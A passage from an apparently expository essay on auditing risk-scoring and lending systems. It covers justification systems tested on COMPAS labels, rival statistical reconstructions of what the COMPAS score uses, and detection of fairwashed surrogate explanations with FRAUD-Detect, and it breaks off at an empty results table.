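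A more basic weakness is that these statistics describe the defendants' behavior, not the decision system's. "People with your record reoffend more often" can be true even if the system never used the record.

### The four decision systems

Zhou and Joachims tried the justification system on four ways of labelling defendants as low or high risk:

- The original system uses the COMPAS labels, simplified to low and high.
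- The racist system sorts defendants by race and labels them according to their place in that order, with the same proportion of high-risk labels as the original.
- The oracle labels people according to whether they actually reoffended, so it is always right.
- The random system assigns labels by chance, again in the original proportion.

The last two decision systems are controls. The oracle shows how the justifications score when every decision is correct, and the random system shows how they score when the decisions follow no pattern.

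### One case at a time

In the first part of the experiment, defendants cannot compare their cases. A decision counts as defensible if it has at least one acceptable justification. When each justification could use up to two features, the test cases divided as follows.

| Decision system | Justifications for both labels | Only for the label given | Only for the other label | Defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
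| Original | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91% |
| Racist | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88% |
| Oracle | 846 | 286 | 103 | 92% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83% |

For 846 of the 1,235 defendants, or 68%, either label had an acceptable justification, so someone could use a true statistic to defend whichever label a decision system gave them. The count is the same in every row because it depends only on the defendants' features and the reference set.

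The four systems differ only on the remaining 389 cases, where the statistics all support the same decision. The racist rule made that decision in 62% of these cases, compared with 73% for the original system and 47% for the random one. Overall, 88% of the racist rule's decisions were defensible. The oracle's decisions were all correct, but 8% were not defensible, so a decision without a good justification is not necessarily a bad one.

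Zhou and Joachims assume, without testing it on people, that a justification that meets their requirements will satisfy the person who receives it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) ran a related experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They showed 83 participants the model's predictions for eight candidates, along with varying amounts of accurate but mostly irrelevant information, and asked them to make their own predictions of the results.

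Participants who saw the most information followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Only three participants partly understood what the model was using, and none fully did. This gives the assumption some support, but the participants had nothing at stake, and a defendant whose release depends on the score may be harder to satisfy.

### How true statistics can support both labels

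A defendant described by six features belongs to 21 groups that a justification could cite, 6 defined by a single feature and 15 by a pair. Including groups defined by three features raises the total to 41.

Suppose a defendant has several prior convictions but faces only a minor charge. People with that many convictions may reoffend more often than average, while people facing that charge may reoffend less often. A court can then cite the convictions if it has to defend a high-risk label, or the charge if it has to defend a low-risk one. The statistics don't determine which group is the right one for judging this defendant.

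Zhou and Joachims attribute the result to the multiple comparisons problem: if you run enough significance tests, some will succeed by chance. They deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, since a defendant who sees one justification does not know how many the organisation tried. At a 5% error rate, about one of 21 tests would succeed by luck even if no group differed from the average. (Their test is somewhat stricter than that, because it requires two intervals not to overlap.)

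I doubt chance is the main cause, though. People with long records and people with minor charges may really have different reoffending rates, and no statistical correction would remove a real difference. A stricter test would rule out flukes and many small groups, but the organisation could still choose between large groups whose rates are reliably above and below average.

Allowing a third feature raised the number of cases with justifications for both labels only from 846 to 850, because more combinations became available but fewer of the smaller groups reached significance.

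### All cases together

An auditor who sees every case, decision and justification can look for contradictions. So for each case, the system chooses one justification that supports the decision and conflicts with few decisions in the reference set. Zhou and Joachims assume that the system's designers know which scores the auditor will use.

Zhou and Joachims tested two versions, which differ in what they do when no acceptable justification supports the decision. The "agree-only" version gives no justification, and the scores exclude those cases. The "must-justify" version gives one that contradicts the decision, for example by telling someone with a low-risk label that similar people are more likely to reoffend. The table shows the scores with up to two features. Coverage is the share of cases that received a justification.

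| Decision system | Agree-only: coverage | Agree-only: sufficiency | Must-justify: consistency | Must-justify: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0.667 | 0.905 | 0.648 |
| Racist | 88% | 0.612 | 0.894 | 0.595 |
| Oracle | 92% | 0.665 | 0.907 | 0.645 |
| Random | 83% | 0.493 | 0.855 | 0.493 |

The agree-only columns omit consistency because it is always 1. A group's reoffending rate is either above or below average, so each justification can support only one label, and the agree-only version uses a justification only for people who received the label it supports. Any two people with the same justification therefore have the same label, even when the labels are random. Contradictions show up as missing justifications instead, so an auditor should always check coverage alongside consistency.

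Consistency is not much better as a test of the must-justify version. With up to three features, it rises to 0.989 for both the original and the racist system. The oracle scores 0.988, slightly below the racist system, and even the random system scores 0.986. Consistency is perfect if everyone who receives a particular justification has a low-risk label, even if the statistic in that justification points to high risk.

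Sufficiency does separate the systems, with the racist rule scoring 0.61 and the original 0.67. However, an auditor who had only the racist rule and its official justifications would struggle to interpret the 0.61. Even the oracle reaches only 0.665, because two facts about a criminal record cannot fully separate people who reoffend from those who do not. Most of the shortfall from 1 would therefore remain even with perfect decisions.

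The racist rule loses a little more because its labels are less closely related to criminal records, but racism is not the only possible reason. A decision system could also copy the original label for some defendants and pick a label at random for the rest. As the random share grows from 0% to 100%, sufficiency should fall from about 0.67 to 0.49. At some point it will match the racist rule's 0.61, even though this system is careless rather than racist.

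Zhou and Joachims conclude that there is no intuitive threshold for deciding that justifications are malicious. Comparing the score with those of other decision systems, as in the table, would help, but an auditor may not be able to do this. It requires running the organisation's justification system on decisions the organisation never made. Zhou and Joachims put this more bluntly in a 2022 workshop version of the paper, calling the comparison "both hard and unhelpful". A decision system could also score well just because it happens to suit the form of the justifications.

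### A rival that can cite race

The alternative is to keep the decisions fixed and change the justification system. Zhou and Joachims did this by building a rival system that a suspicious auditor might use. It is the agree-only version with up to three features, but it can now cite race as one of them.

| Decision system | Coverage without race | Coverage with race | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race | Rise in sufficiency |
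|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.6% | 95.3% | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.016 |
| Racist | 88.3% | 99.4% | 0.617 | 0.923 | 0.305 |
| Oracle | 91.7% | 95.3% | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.013 |
| Random | 83.5% | 89.4% | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.005 |

Sufficiency rises from 0.617 to 0.923 for the racist rule but barely changes for the other three systems. The rival can also justify almost all of the racist rule's decisions, leaving 7 cases without a justification instead of 144.

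Sufficiency does not reach 1 even when the rule uses only race, probably because the rule has to produce a fixed proportion of high-risk labels. In the larger file of 7,214 people, COMPAS rated 46% above low risk, and about 51% of the 6,172 defendants are Black. If the rule assigns high-risk labels to Black defendants first, there are too few for all of them, so some get a low-risk label. Citing race alone would then have a sufficiency of about 0.9.

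An auditor could have caught this rule more simply, with a table of labels by race. The rival is more useful when such a table is ambiguous. In ProPublica's figures for the larger file, COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants above low risk but only 35% of white defendants. Yet allowing race as a reason raises the sufficiency for the original labels by only 0.016, so race adds little once the justifications can include criminal history. This distinguishes COMPAS from a rule that simply sorts people by race, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since criminal history could reflect unequal policing.

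### The trade-off with uniqueness

The rival has an unfair advantage because an extra feature lets it divide people into smaller groups, and a justification that fits only one person automatically has a sufficiency of 1. Uniqueness rose for all four systems.

| Decision system | Uniqueness without race | Uniqueness with race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.076 |
| Racist | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Oracle | 0.039 | 0.075 |
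| Random | 0.051 | 0.086 |

Zhou and Joachims say it is hard to keep uniqueness constant when the justification systems have different features, and they offer no rule for how much extra sufficiency should make up for a given rise in uniqueness.

In this experiment, though, the trade-off cannot explain the result for the racist rule. Its uniqueness rose the least, by about 0.017. Even if all the additional unique justifications went from average sufficiency to a perfect score, average sufficiency would rise by less than 0.01, but it actually rose by 0.305. For the original system, the same calculation accounts for about 0.012 of the 0.016 rise, so the small rises could be mostly a side effect of smaller groups.

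A change in coverage could also distort the comparison, because sufficiency with race is an average over more cases. For the racist rule, the rival justified 137 additional decisions. Even if each of them had a sufficiency of 1, the cases that already had justifications would have to average about 0.91 to produce the overall score of 0.923, so sufficiency rose sharply for those cases too. For the original system, additional cases with perfect scores could explain most of the rise.

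Zhou and Joachims do not report margins of error. As a rough guide, a simple proportion from 1,235 cases has a standard error of about 0.014, so a rise of 0.016 is weak evidence of a real increase.

### Harder cases than the experiment tried

The racist rule is an easy case for an audit because it uses only race. A real decision system that discriminates is more likely to give race a small weight alongside legitimate factors, and Zhou and Joachims did not test such a system.

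Suppose 200 defendants have the same criminal record, 100 of them Black and 100 white. The decision system labels 60 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white defendants as high risk. If everyone gets the same justification, sufficiency is 0.5, because half the defendants have each label. If the rival gives each race its own justification, sufficiency is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A Black defendant is 20 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label than a white defendant with the same record, but sufficiency rises by only 0.02.

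With two groups of equal size, the rise is half the square of the difference in treatment. A difference of 100 points gives a rise of 0.5, and a difference of 20 points gives 0.02. The measure is therefore much better at detecting crude discrimination than moderate discrimination. For comparison, the oracle does not use race at all, and its sufficiency rose by 0.013. (The calculation gives every defendant a justification. An agree-only system leaves out some of the awkward cases, which would make the rise larger.)

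A decision system could also discriminate through a feature correlated with race. For example, it might label all defendants from certain districts high risk and everyone else low risk. If half of all defendants live in those districts, and 80% of them are Black compared with 20% of defendants elsewhere, a rival that cites race has a sufficiency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one that cites the district has a sufficiency of 1. An auditor who tried only race would detect a problem but identify the wrong rule. As with the lender that looked only at debt, a lawful factor with the same correlation would produce the same score for race.

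Finally, the experiment assumes that the auditor suspects race is a factor and has it in the records. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the same limitation in a method for checking recruitment software. The auditor submits each application twice, once unchanged and once with the suspected stand-ins for a protected trait neutralised, and flags it if the outcome changes. Every flagged decision does change under this test, but the method misses influence through any stand-in the auditor did not think of.

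One remedy is to try many features, but an auditor who tries a hundred will find some that seem to improve the score by chance. The organisation's search for justifications has the same drawback.

### Searching for the hidden feature

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, extend the idea of auditing from records alone with a method that considers all the recorded features at once. It estimates the output for a case from whatever features are known:

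estimated output = F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) )

G is the starting guess when nothing about the case is known. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much learning feature j's value should change that guess, and the sum covers only the known features. For yes-or-no decisions, F converts the total into a probability. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides random sets of features, so that the estimate has to work reasonably well whichever features are known. The feature with the largest fⱼ(xⱼ), ignoring the sign, counts as the most important for that case.

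Rawal and colleagues tested a new explanation method on models of reoffending and loan approval that hide their use of race or gender. The models detect the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and use an irrelevant feature to decide them, but still make discriminatory decisions about real people. In all ten experiments, the new method ranked the protected feature first in more than 89% of its explanations, and in six it did so every time. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of their explanations in all but one experiment.

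This makes the auditor's job easier, because the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular feature in advance. The feature still has to be in the records, or the auditor has to add it from elsewhere, which the method allows. The hidden models in these tests also based their real decisions on the protected feature, so weak reliance on it is untested here too.

Correlated features are probably still a problem. The method has to work with any subset of the features, so it is likely to give race some importance whenever race helps to predict the output, even if the decision system used only the district. Rawal and colleagues state that they measure what predicts a decision and make no causal assumptions.

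They also show what can go wrong when an auditor without access to a system builds an imitation of it and explains that instead. They repeated an investigation of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, using five imitation models that were 69% to 72% accurate. SHAP gave a different account of which features mattered for different imitations, so Amazon could have disputed any account by pointing to another. Their own method needs no imitation of this kind. Using it, they too found that Amazon's own brands had an advantage, but they also found that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller, which the earlier analysis had missed.

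### Auditing without official explanations

Zhou and Joachims point out that an auditor can make their most informative comparison without a right to an explanation. The auditor needs the decision contexts and outputs, and can write both justification systems. They conclude that giving outsiders access to these records may do more to expose an unfair decision system than requiring the organisation to explain its decisions.

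This is convincing as a way to find out whether the decisions depend on race. It is less convincing as a way to show that the organisation's stated reasons are manipulative, since the auditor then needs those reasons too. In the experiment, the official system and the rival differed in only one feature, so any difference in their scores came from that feature. A real organisation's reasons would also differ from the auditor's in other ways, such as wording and level of detail, and the auditor would have to separate those differences from the effect of the hidden feature.

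Zhou and Joachims still see a use for official explanations outside fairness audits. An organisation that acts in good faith can use them to help people understand a decision or see what they could change. Zhou and Joachims also encourage people to share their decisions and justifications with each other.

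## What the COMPAS score uses: rival explanations of one public dataset

In Zhou and Joachims's experiment, the justifications for the original COMPAS labels improved very little when they could include race. Researchers had already been arguing for years about what the score depends on. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so outsiders had to propose explanations and test them against the scores, mostly using the Broward County records ProPublica had published. Their explanations differ on race, age and criminal history.

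### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used logistic regression, which models outcomes with only two values, on data from 6,172 defendants. The two values were a low score and a medium or high score. A positive coefficient means higher odds of a medium or high score.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 0.076 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | 0.099 |
| Black | 0.477 | 0.069 |
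| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.311 | 0.067 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 |
| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 |

The regression's constant describes a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9%. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. This matches ProPublica's published finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. In a similar regression on the score for violent crime, with 4,020 defendants, the corresponding figure was 77%. These percentages don't apply to every defendant. In the first regression, if both men had five prior offences, their chances would be 45.5% and 57.3%, so the Black man's would be 26% higher.

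ProPublica wrote in its main news story that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. A regression can't establish that, because the coefficient for race measures whatever difference between Black and white defendants remains after adjusting for the other factors. That difference could come from race itself, from something correlated with race that is missing from the records, such as employment, or from a factor that the model includes in the wrong form.

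### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page critique, and ProPublica answered its technical points one by one in *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Several of Northpointe's objections concerned the regression.

Northpointe argued that the analysis ignored the different reoffending rates of Black and white defendants. ProPublica correctly replied that the regression adjusts for reoffending. Northpointe also objected to treating medium and high scores as one category. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's user guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. Counting only high scores made one of the disparities larger. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to have a high score, but only about twice as likely to have a medium or high score.

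The most important objection here was that the regression was misspecified, meaning that it left out relevant factors or gave them the wrong form. ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether race was related to the score after adjusting for other factors, not to predict who would reoffend. But a misspecified model can give the wrong answer to that question too.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), who were outside the company, also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the report relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

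### How age can look like race, and race like age

Suppose a scoring tool gives 6 points to everyone aged 25 to 34 and 4 points to everyone aged 35 to 44. It does not use race. An auditor has the scores of 200 defendants.

| | Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 70 | 30 | 5.4 |
| White defendants | 40 | 60 | 4.8 |

If the auditor's model has a single age band from 25 to 44, it cannot distinguish the younger defendants from the older ones. Race is the only factor left to account for the 0.6-point gap, so the model attributes the whole gap to it. Splitting the age band in two removes the apparent effect of race and lets the model predict every score exactly.

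Now suppose the tool ignores age and gives 6 points to Black defendants and 4 to white defendants. An auditor who uses both age bands but leaves out race will find an average of 5.3 for the younger group and 4.7 for the older one. The tool will appear to score young people slightly higher for their age, although it uses only race. A model that includes race would again predict every score exactly.

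In both situations the better-fitting model is the correct one, but only because the records contain the factor that the tool uses and each age band includes people of both races. If all the Black defendants were under 35 and all the white defendants were older, the auditor could not tell a rule based on age from one based on race, because both would fit equally well.

### Reconstructing the effect of age

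Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that something like the first error had happened to ProPublica. They began with the official explanation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives this formula for the violence score, with an undisclosed weight w for each item:

score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

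The last three items are subscales, each combining several questionnaire answers. Only the two age items can lower the score. Someone with no criminal record, whose first arrest is the current one and who has the lowest value on every subscale, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line.

Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores, which Northpointe converts to a 1-to-10 scale, against age and found that the lower edge was a curve. They approximated it with connected straight lines, using 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score. For the general score, the lines fall by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 a year from then to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. For the violence score, they fall by 0.205 points a year up to about 22 and by 0.025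 a year after 48.

In a 2018 preprint with the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. This is inaccurate, since ProPublica's regression used three age bands. In the published version, they write more cautiously that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age".

The criticism still has merit because the age bands fit the reconstructed curve badly. The curve for the general score falls by 0.82 points between ages 25 and 45, but the regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points more than a 33-year-old, and a regression with these bands could attribute some of that difference to race.

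A direct way to find out how much would be to rerun the regression with the curve in place of the bands and see how far the race coefficient of 0.477 falls. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that a better age term could reduce the problem, but thought that this missed the larger point about secrecy. Their main test was different. They subtracted the age curve from each score and used four statistical methods to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. These are the typical errors (root mean square errors) that Rudin and colleagues reported for the general score:

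| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

For every model that used race, Rudin and colleagues found another that did almost as well without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

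But even a small improvement in error can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. In the linear model, including race reduces the average squared error by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011. If half the defendants are Black, a gap of d points between Black and other defendants would reduce it by at most d²/4, so d would have to be at least 0.21. For people under 33, a four-year difference in age has about the same effect. This rough calculation ignores sampling error. The table therefore supports the claim that COMPAS does not *necessarily* depend on race, since something missing from the records could produce a gap of this size. It gives weaker support to the claim that ProPublica's conclusion was wrong.

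The age curve is correct only if, at most ages, the data include someone with the lowest value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but had no data on vocation and education or on substance abuse. If few 19-year-olds have the best possible answers about work and education, the lowest scores at 19 will be too high and the curve will look steeper than the real effect of age.

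Rudin and colleagues also showed that unequal error rates do not by themselves show that a score uses race. ProPublica had found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend got a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. (This 45% is separate from the 45% in the regression.) A rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, produced a gap of about 10 percentage points in the same direction. The COMPAS gap is larger, so age alone does not account for all of it.

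### The developer's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal". They said that the guide was for practitioners and that details of how the model transforms its variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quoted this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and took it as a sign that the model may well transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured. They also objected that an equation is hardly an informal description, and that practitioners or reporters could misread it just as they had.

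This outcome is awkward for an auditor because Rudin and colleagues relied on the guide to determine which items enter the score and which of them can lower it, but rejected its description of the form of the age term. If the formula is informal, the parts they relied on could be inexact too.

Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that the test for any remaining effect of age after subtracting the curve always included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

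The other point was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. Correcting this one changed the results. The original paper had found surprisingly little dependence on criminal history, and Rudin and colleagues had warned that the score might instead depend heavily on questions related to poverty. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear, so using the wrong records probably explains part of the earlier finding.

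The parties also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses or needs. Critics often said it used 137. The company, which also trades as equivant, had already rejected that number in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, explaining that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, but questioned whether it needed even those, since much simpler models predict about as well.

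### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed a more general method. It is for auditors who have the scores, the real outcomes and at least some of the features, but cannot submit queries. It has five steps:

1. Plot the scores against the outcomes. If equal steps in the score do not correspond to equal steps in risk (measured in log-odds), rescale the scores so that they do. COMPAS did not need this.
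2. Fit a surrogate model to the scores. Here the auditor builds the surrogate to investigate the score, whereas a decision-maker might issue one to defend its decisions.
3. Fit a second model of the same type, with the same cases and features, to the real outcomes, such as whether each person reoffended.
4. For each feature, subtract its contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the surrogate, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
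5. Test whether the data lack features that the scored model uses.

Both models have the form

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the prediction, g puts it on a scale on which contributions can be added, and h₀ is a constant. Each hᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each hᵢⱼ is an optional term for two features in combination. The data determine the shapes of the curves, so the auditor does not have to choose age bands or assume a straight line. If the difference in step 4 is positive for some group, the score gives that group more risk than the outcomes support.

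Tan and colleagues first tried the method on systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for estimating how likely someone stopped by the New York police is to have a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The formula is a good control because the correct explanation was known in advance. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, and the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

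The other check used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they contained information about shootings that the score had left out.

For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model agreed about prior offences and, between the ages of 20 and 70, about age. They disagreed on three other points:

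- Black defendants got more risk from the score than their reoffending supported, and white defendants got less.
- Women also got too much risk from the score, and men too little.
- The surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model put the highest risk at the youngest ages. The models also differed for people over 70.

Only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, and 0.5% were over 70, so the results for these ages are less certain. The result for race does not depend on age bands and supports ProPublica's finding of a disparity, but it does not show that race is an input to COMPAS. Tan and colleagues include protected features in the surrogate because a score can treat racial groups differently through other, correlated features. They also warn that the outcomes may reflect discrimination against Black people.

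Tan and colleagues also applied the method to 2007–2011 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They found that having a mortgage raised the real risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years, but the company's risk scores changed much less. They suggest that Lending Club may have updated its scoring model cautiously, with a delay. Because the method compares every feature, no one had to suspect this difference in advance.

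### Testing for missing features

The test in step 5 uses the cases that the two models get wrong. Suppose the score uses a person's employment, employment also predicts reoffending, and the auditor's data do not include it. The surrogate will then miss some of the variation in the scores, and the outcome model will miss some of the variation in reoffending, often for the same people. The two models' errors should therefore be positively correlated.

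For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For Lending Club and the New York formula, the intervals included zero, and for Chicago they either included zero or came very close to it. Tan and colleagues concluded that the COMPAS data probably lack important features.

The surrogate's typical error was 2.0 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Guessing the average every time would give an error of 2.9 if the scores were evenly spread. A random forest, which can fit much more complicated patterns, did no better. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. More cases or a more flexible model would therefore probably not have helped much.

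The test has a serious weakness in audits for manipulation, because it detects a missing feature only if that feature both influences the score and predicts the outcome. If a lender secretly penalised people for something unrelated to repayment, leaving that feature out would make the surrogate less accurate but would not affect the outcome model, and their errors would not be correlated. Large errors in the surrogate alone would be a better warning sign. The test could also produce a false alarm if both models did badly on the same people simply because those people are hard to predict.

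### Accounts that fit the same records

The reconstruction and the surrogate contradict each other on the youngest defendants. On the reconstruction's age curve, 18-year-olds get the most points of any adults, while the surrogate gives them a low risk. The curve traces the lowest scores at each age, whereas the surrogate estimates an average that is also affected by any unmeasured features correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues criticise the surrogate for this and argue that their own method avoids the problem if its assumptions hold. They also accept that only the designers of COMPAS can verify the reconstruction.

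Rudin and colleagues lacked much of the data that COMPAS uses. Judging from the subscales they list, the general score appears to draw on age and 26 questionnaire items, of which they had 4. For the violence score they had 11 of 26. One question asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. Answers to such questions could account for the remaining racial gap. COMPAS would then be giving Black defendants higher scores for reasons related to poverty, without using race directly. Both sides could then claim to be right, because ProPublica asked whether similar defendants got different scores, while Rudin and colleagues asked what information the formula needs to produce those scores.

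Improving the fit can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, as the curve does for the age bands, without showing that its replacement is right. One way to report this uncertainty is to describe the whole range of models that fit well. Rudin and colleagues mention that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici did this for COMPAS by finding which of all the models that closely imitate the score depend most and least on race.

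Access to the COMPAS formula would settle more than better statistics would. According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS already has all the risk variables and the scoring logic. If so, a regulator could get the formula from an agency and calculate what each item contributes. Defendants do not have this access. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who found an error in his COMPAS form after he was denied parole, but could not show that it had affected his score.

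The outside analyses were at least open to correction. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in ProPublica's work only because its reporters had published their data and code. Rudin's team also published its own code, so others can check its age curve in the same way.

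## Unfair models behind fair surrogates: comparing fidelity between groups

Outsiders used surrogate models to investigate COMPAS. A decision-maker can also fit a surrogate to its own model and give the surrogate to an auditor as the explanation. This makes fairwashing possible. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. For example, a lender whose model favours men might present a small decision tree that treats men and women alike, and claim that it shows how the model decides.

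The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model. Studies since 2019, including *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), have found that a fair-looking surrogate of an unfair model can still have high overall fidelity, even on people outside the group it was fitted to.

Auditors therefore need to check which cases the surrogate gets wrong. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) worked out how those errors must differ between groups and used this result to build a test, FRAUD-Detect (fairness audit detection).

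### What a fair surrogate must get wrong

In this setting, people who suspect bias give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor demands a surrogate from the company and runs the same people's data through it, without needing access to the original model.

Fairness here means demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups. Many other definitions depend on facts that neither the applicants nor the auditor know, such as who would have repaid a loan.

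Let μₐ be the share of group a that the model approves. Of the people the model approves, the surrogate also approves a share Tₐ. Of the people the model refuses, the surrogate approves a share Fₐ. The surrogate's approval rate in group a is then

μₐTₐ + (1 − μₐ)Fₐ

If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

surrogate's gap = (μ₀ − μ₁) × (T − F)

So a surrogate that is equally accurate for both groups shows a smaller gap between them than the model does. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, a gap of 20 percentage points in the model becomes 16 in the surrogate.

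A surrogate of an unfair model can have no gap in only two cases. Either T equals F, which would make the surrogate useless as an imitation, or its error rates differ between the groups, which is what FRAUD-Detect looks for. In the second case, the surrogate has to refuse too many people in the favoured group, approve too many in the other group, or both.

The 4 points go missing when the error rates are equal, but an imperfect surrogate with slightly unequal rates can reproduce the model's gap exactly. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the missing points irreducible and conclude that it is impossible to eliminate fairwashing completely when the model is unfair.

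### Three surrogates with 90% fidelity

Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each of the three surrogates below is wrong on 50 men and 50 women, where "wrong" means that its decision differs from the model's.

| Surrogate | Men: wrong refusals, wrong approvals | Women: wrong refusals, wrong approvals | Approval rates, men and women | Gap in points | Divergence |
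|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 58%, 42% | 16 | 0 |
| B | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 60%, 40% | 20 | 0.02 |
| C | 45, 5 | 5, 45 | 52%, 48% | 4 | 0.24 |

All three surrogates have a fidelity of 90%, but surrogate C hides 16 of the 20 points by refusing 45 men whom the model approved and approving 45 women whom the model refused. Fidelity cannot reveal this because it counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals the same. Calculating it separately for men and women would not help, since it is 90% for both.

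### How FRAUD-Detect works

The last column of the table is the number that FRAUD-Detect uses. The auditor calculates it as follows:

1. Run everyone who supplied a decision through the surrogate.
2. For each group, calculate four rates: T, F, 1 − T (the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate refuses) and 1 − F (the share of the model's refusals that it also refuses).
3. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of rates, Σ c₀ × ln(c₀/c₁), where c₀ is a rate in one group and c₁ is the same rate in the other. The divergence is 0 if the groups have identical rates.
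4. Treat the surrogate as fairwashed if the divergence is above a cut-off.

For surrogate C, the four rates are 0.85, 0.025, 0.15 and 0.975 for men, and 0.975, 0.15, 0.025 and 0.85 for women, so the divergence is 0.24. The rates add up to 2 for each group, and software that first rescales them to add up to 1 would give 0.12. Swapping the two groups in the formula can also change the result. A cut-off is therefore meaningless unless the auditor also specifies the scaling and the order of the groups.

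A simpler test would compare the gap between groups in the decisions, which is 20 points, with the gap in the surrogate, which is 4. Shamsabadi and colleagues reject this test because even an honestly built surrogate can have a different gap from its model. That is true, but such a surrogate can also have unequal error rates, so the same objection applies to comparing error rates. Surrogate B reproduces the gap perfectly and still has a higher divergence than surrogate A, which understates the gap.

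An auditor with these records also already knows that the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women. The auditor would use FRAUD-Detect to judge whether the company's explanation conceals this disparity, not to find it.

### Results on three datasets

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, grouping people by race in COMPAS, by gender in Adult, and by age in Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign. The age groups were people aged 30 to 60 and everyone else. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset (AdaBoost, gradient boosted trees, random forests and deep neural networks) and explained them with logistic regressions and decision trees. They repeated everything on ten random splits of the data.

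Divergence rose as the surrogates became fairer. For decision trees imitating a random forest on the COMPAS data, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence. In some cases, honest and fairwashed surrogates differed by more than 0.6.

The averages for what Shamsabadi and colleagues call 5% and 50% fairwashing are less impressive. The ranges below cover the eight combinations of model and surrogate.

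| Dataset | Average divergence at 5% fairwashing | Average divergence at 50% fairwashing |
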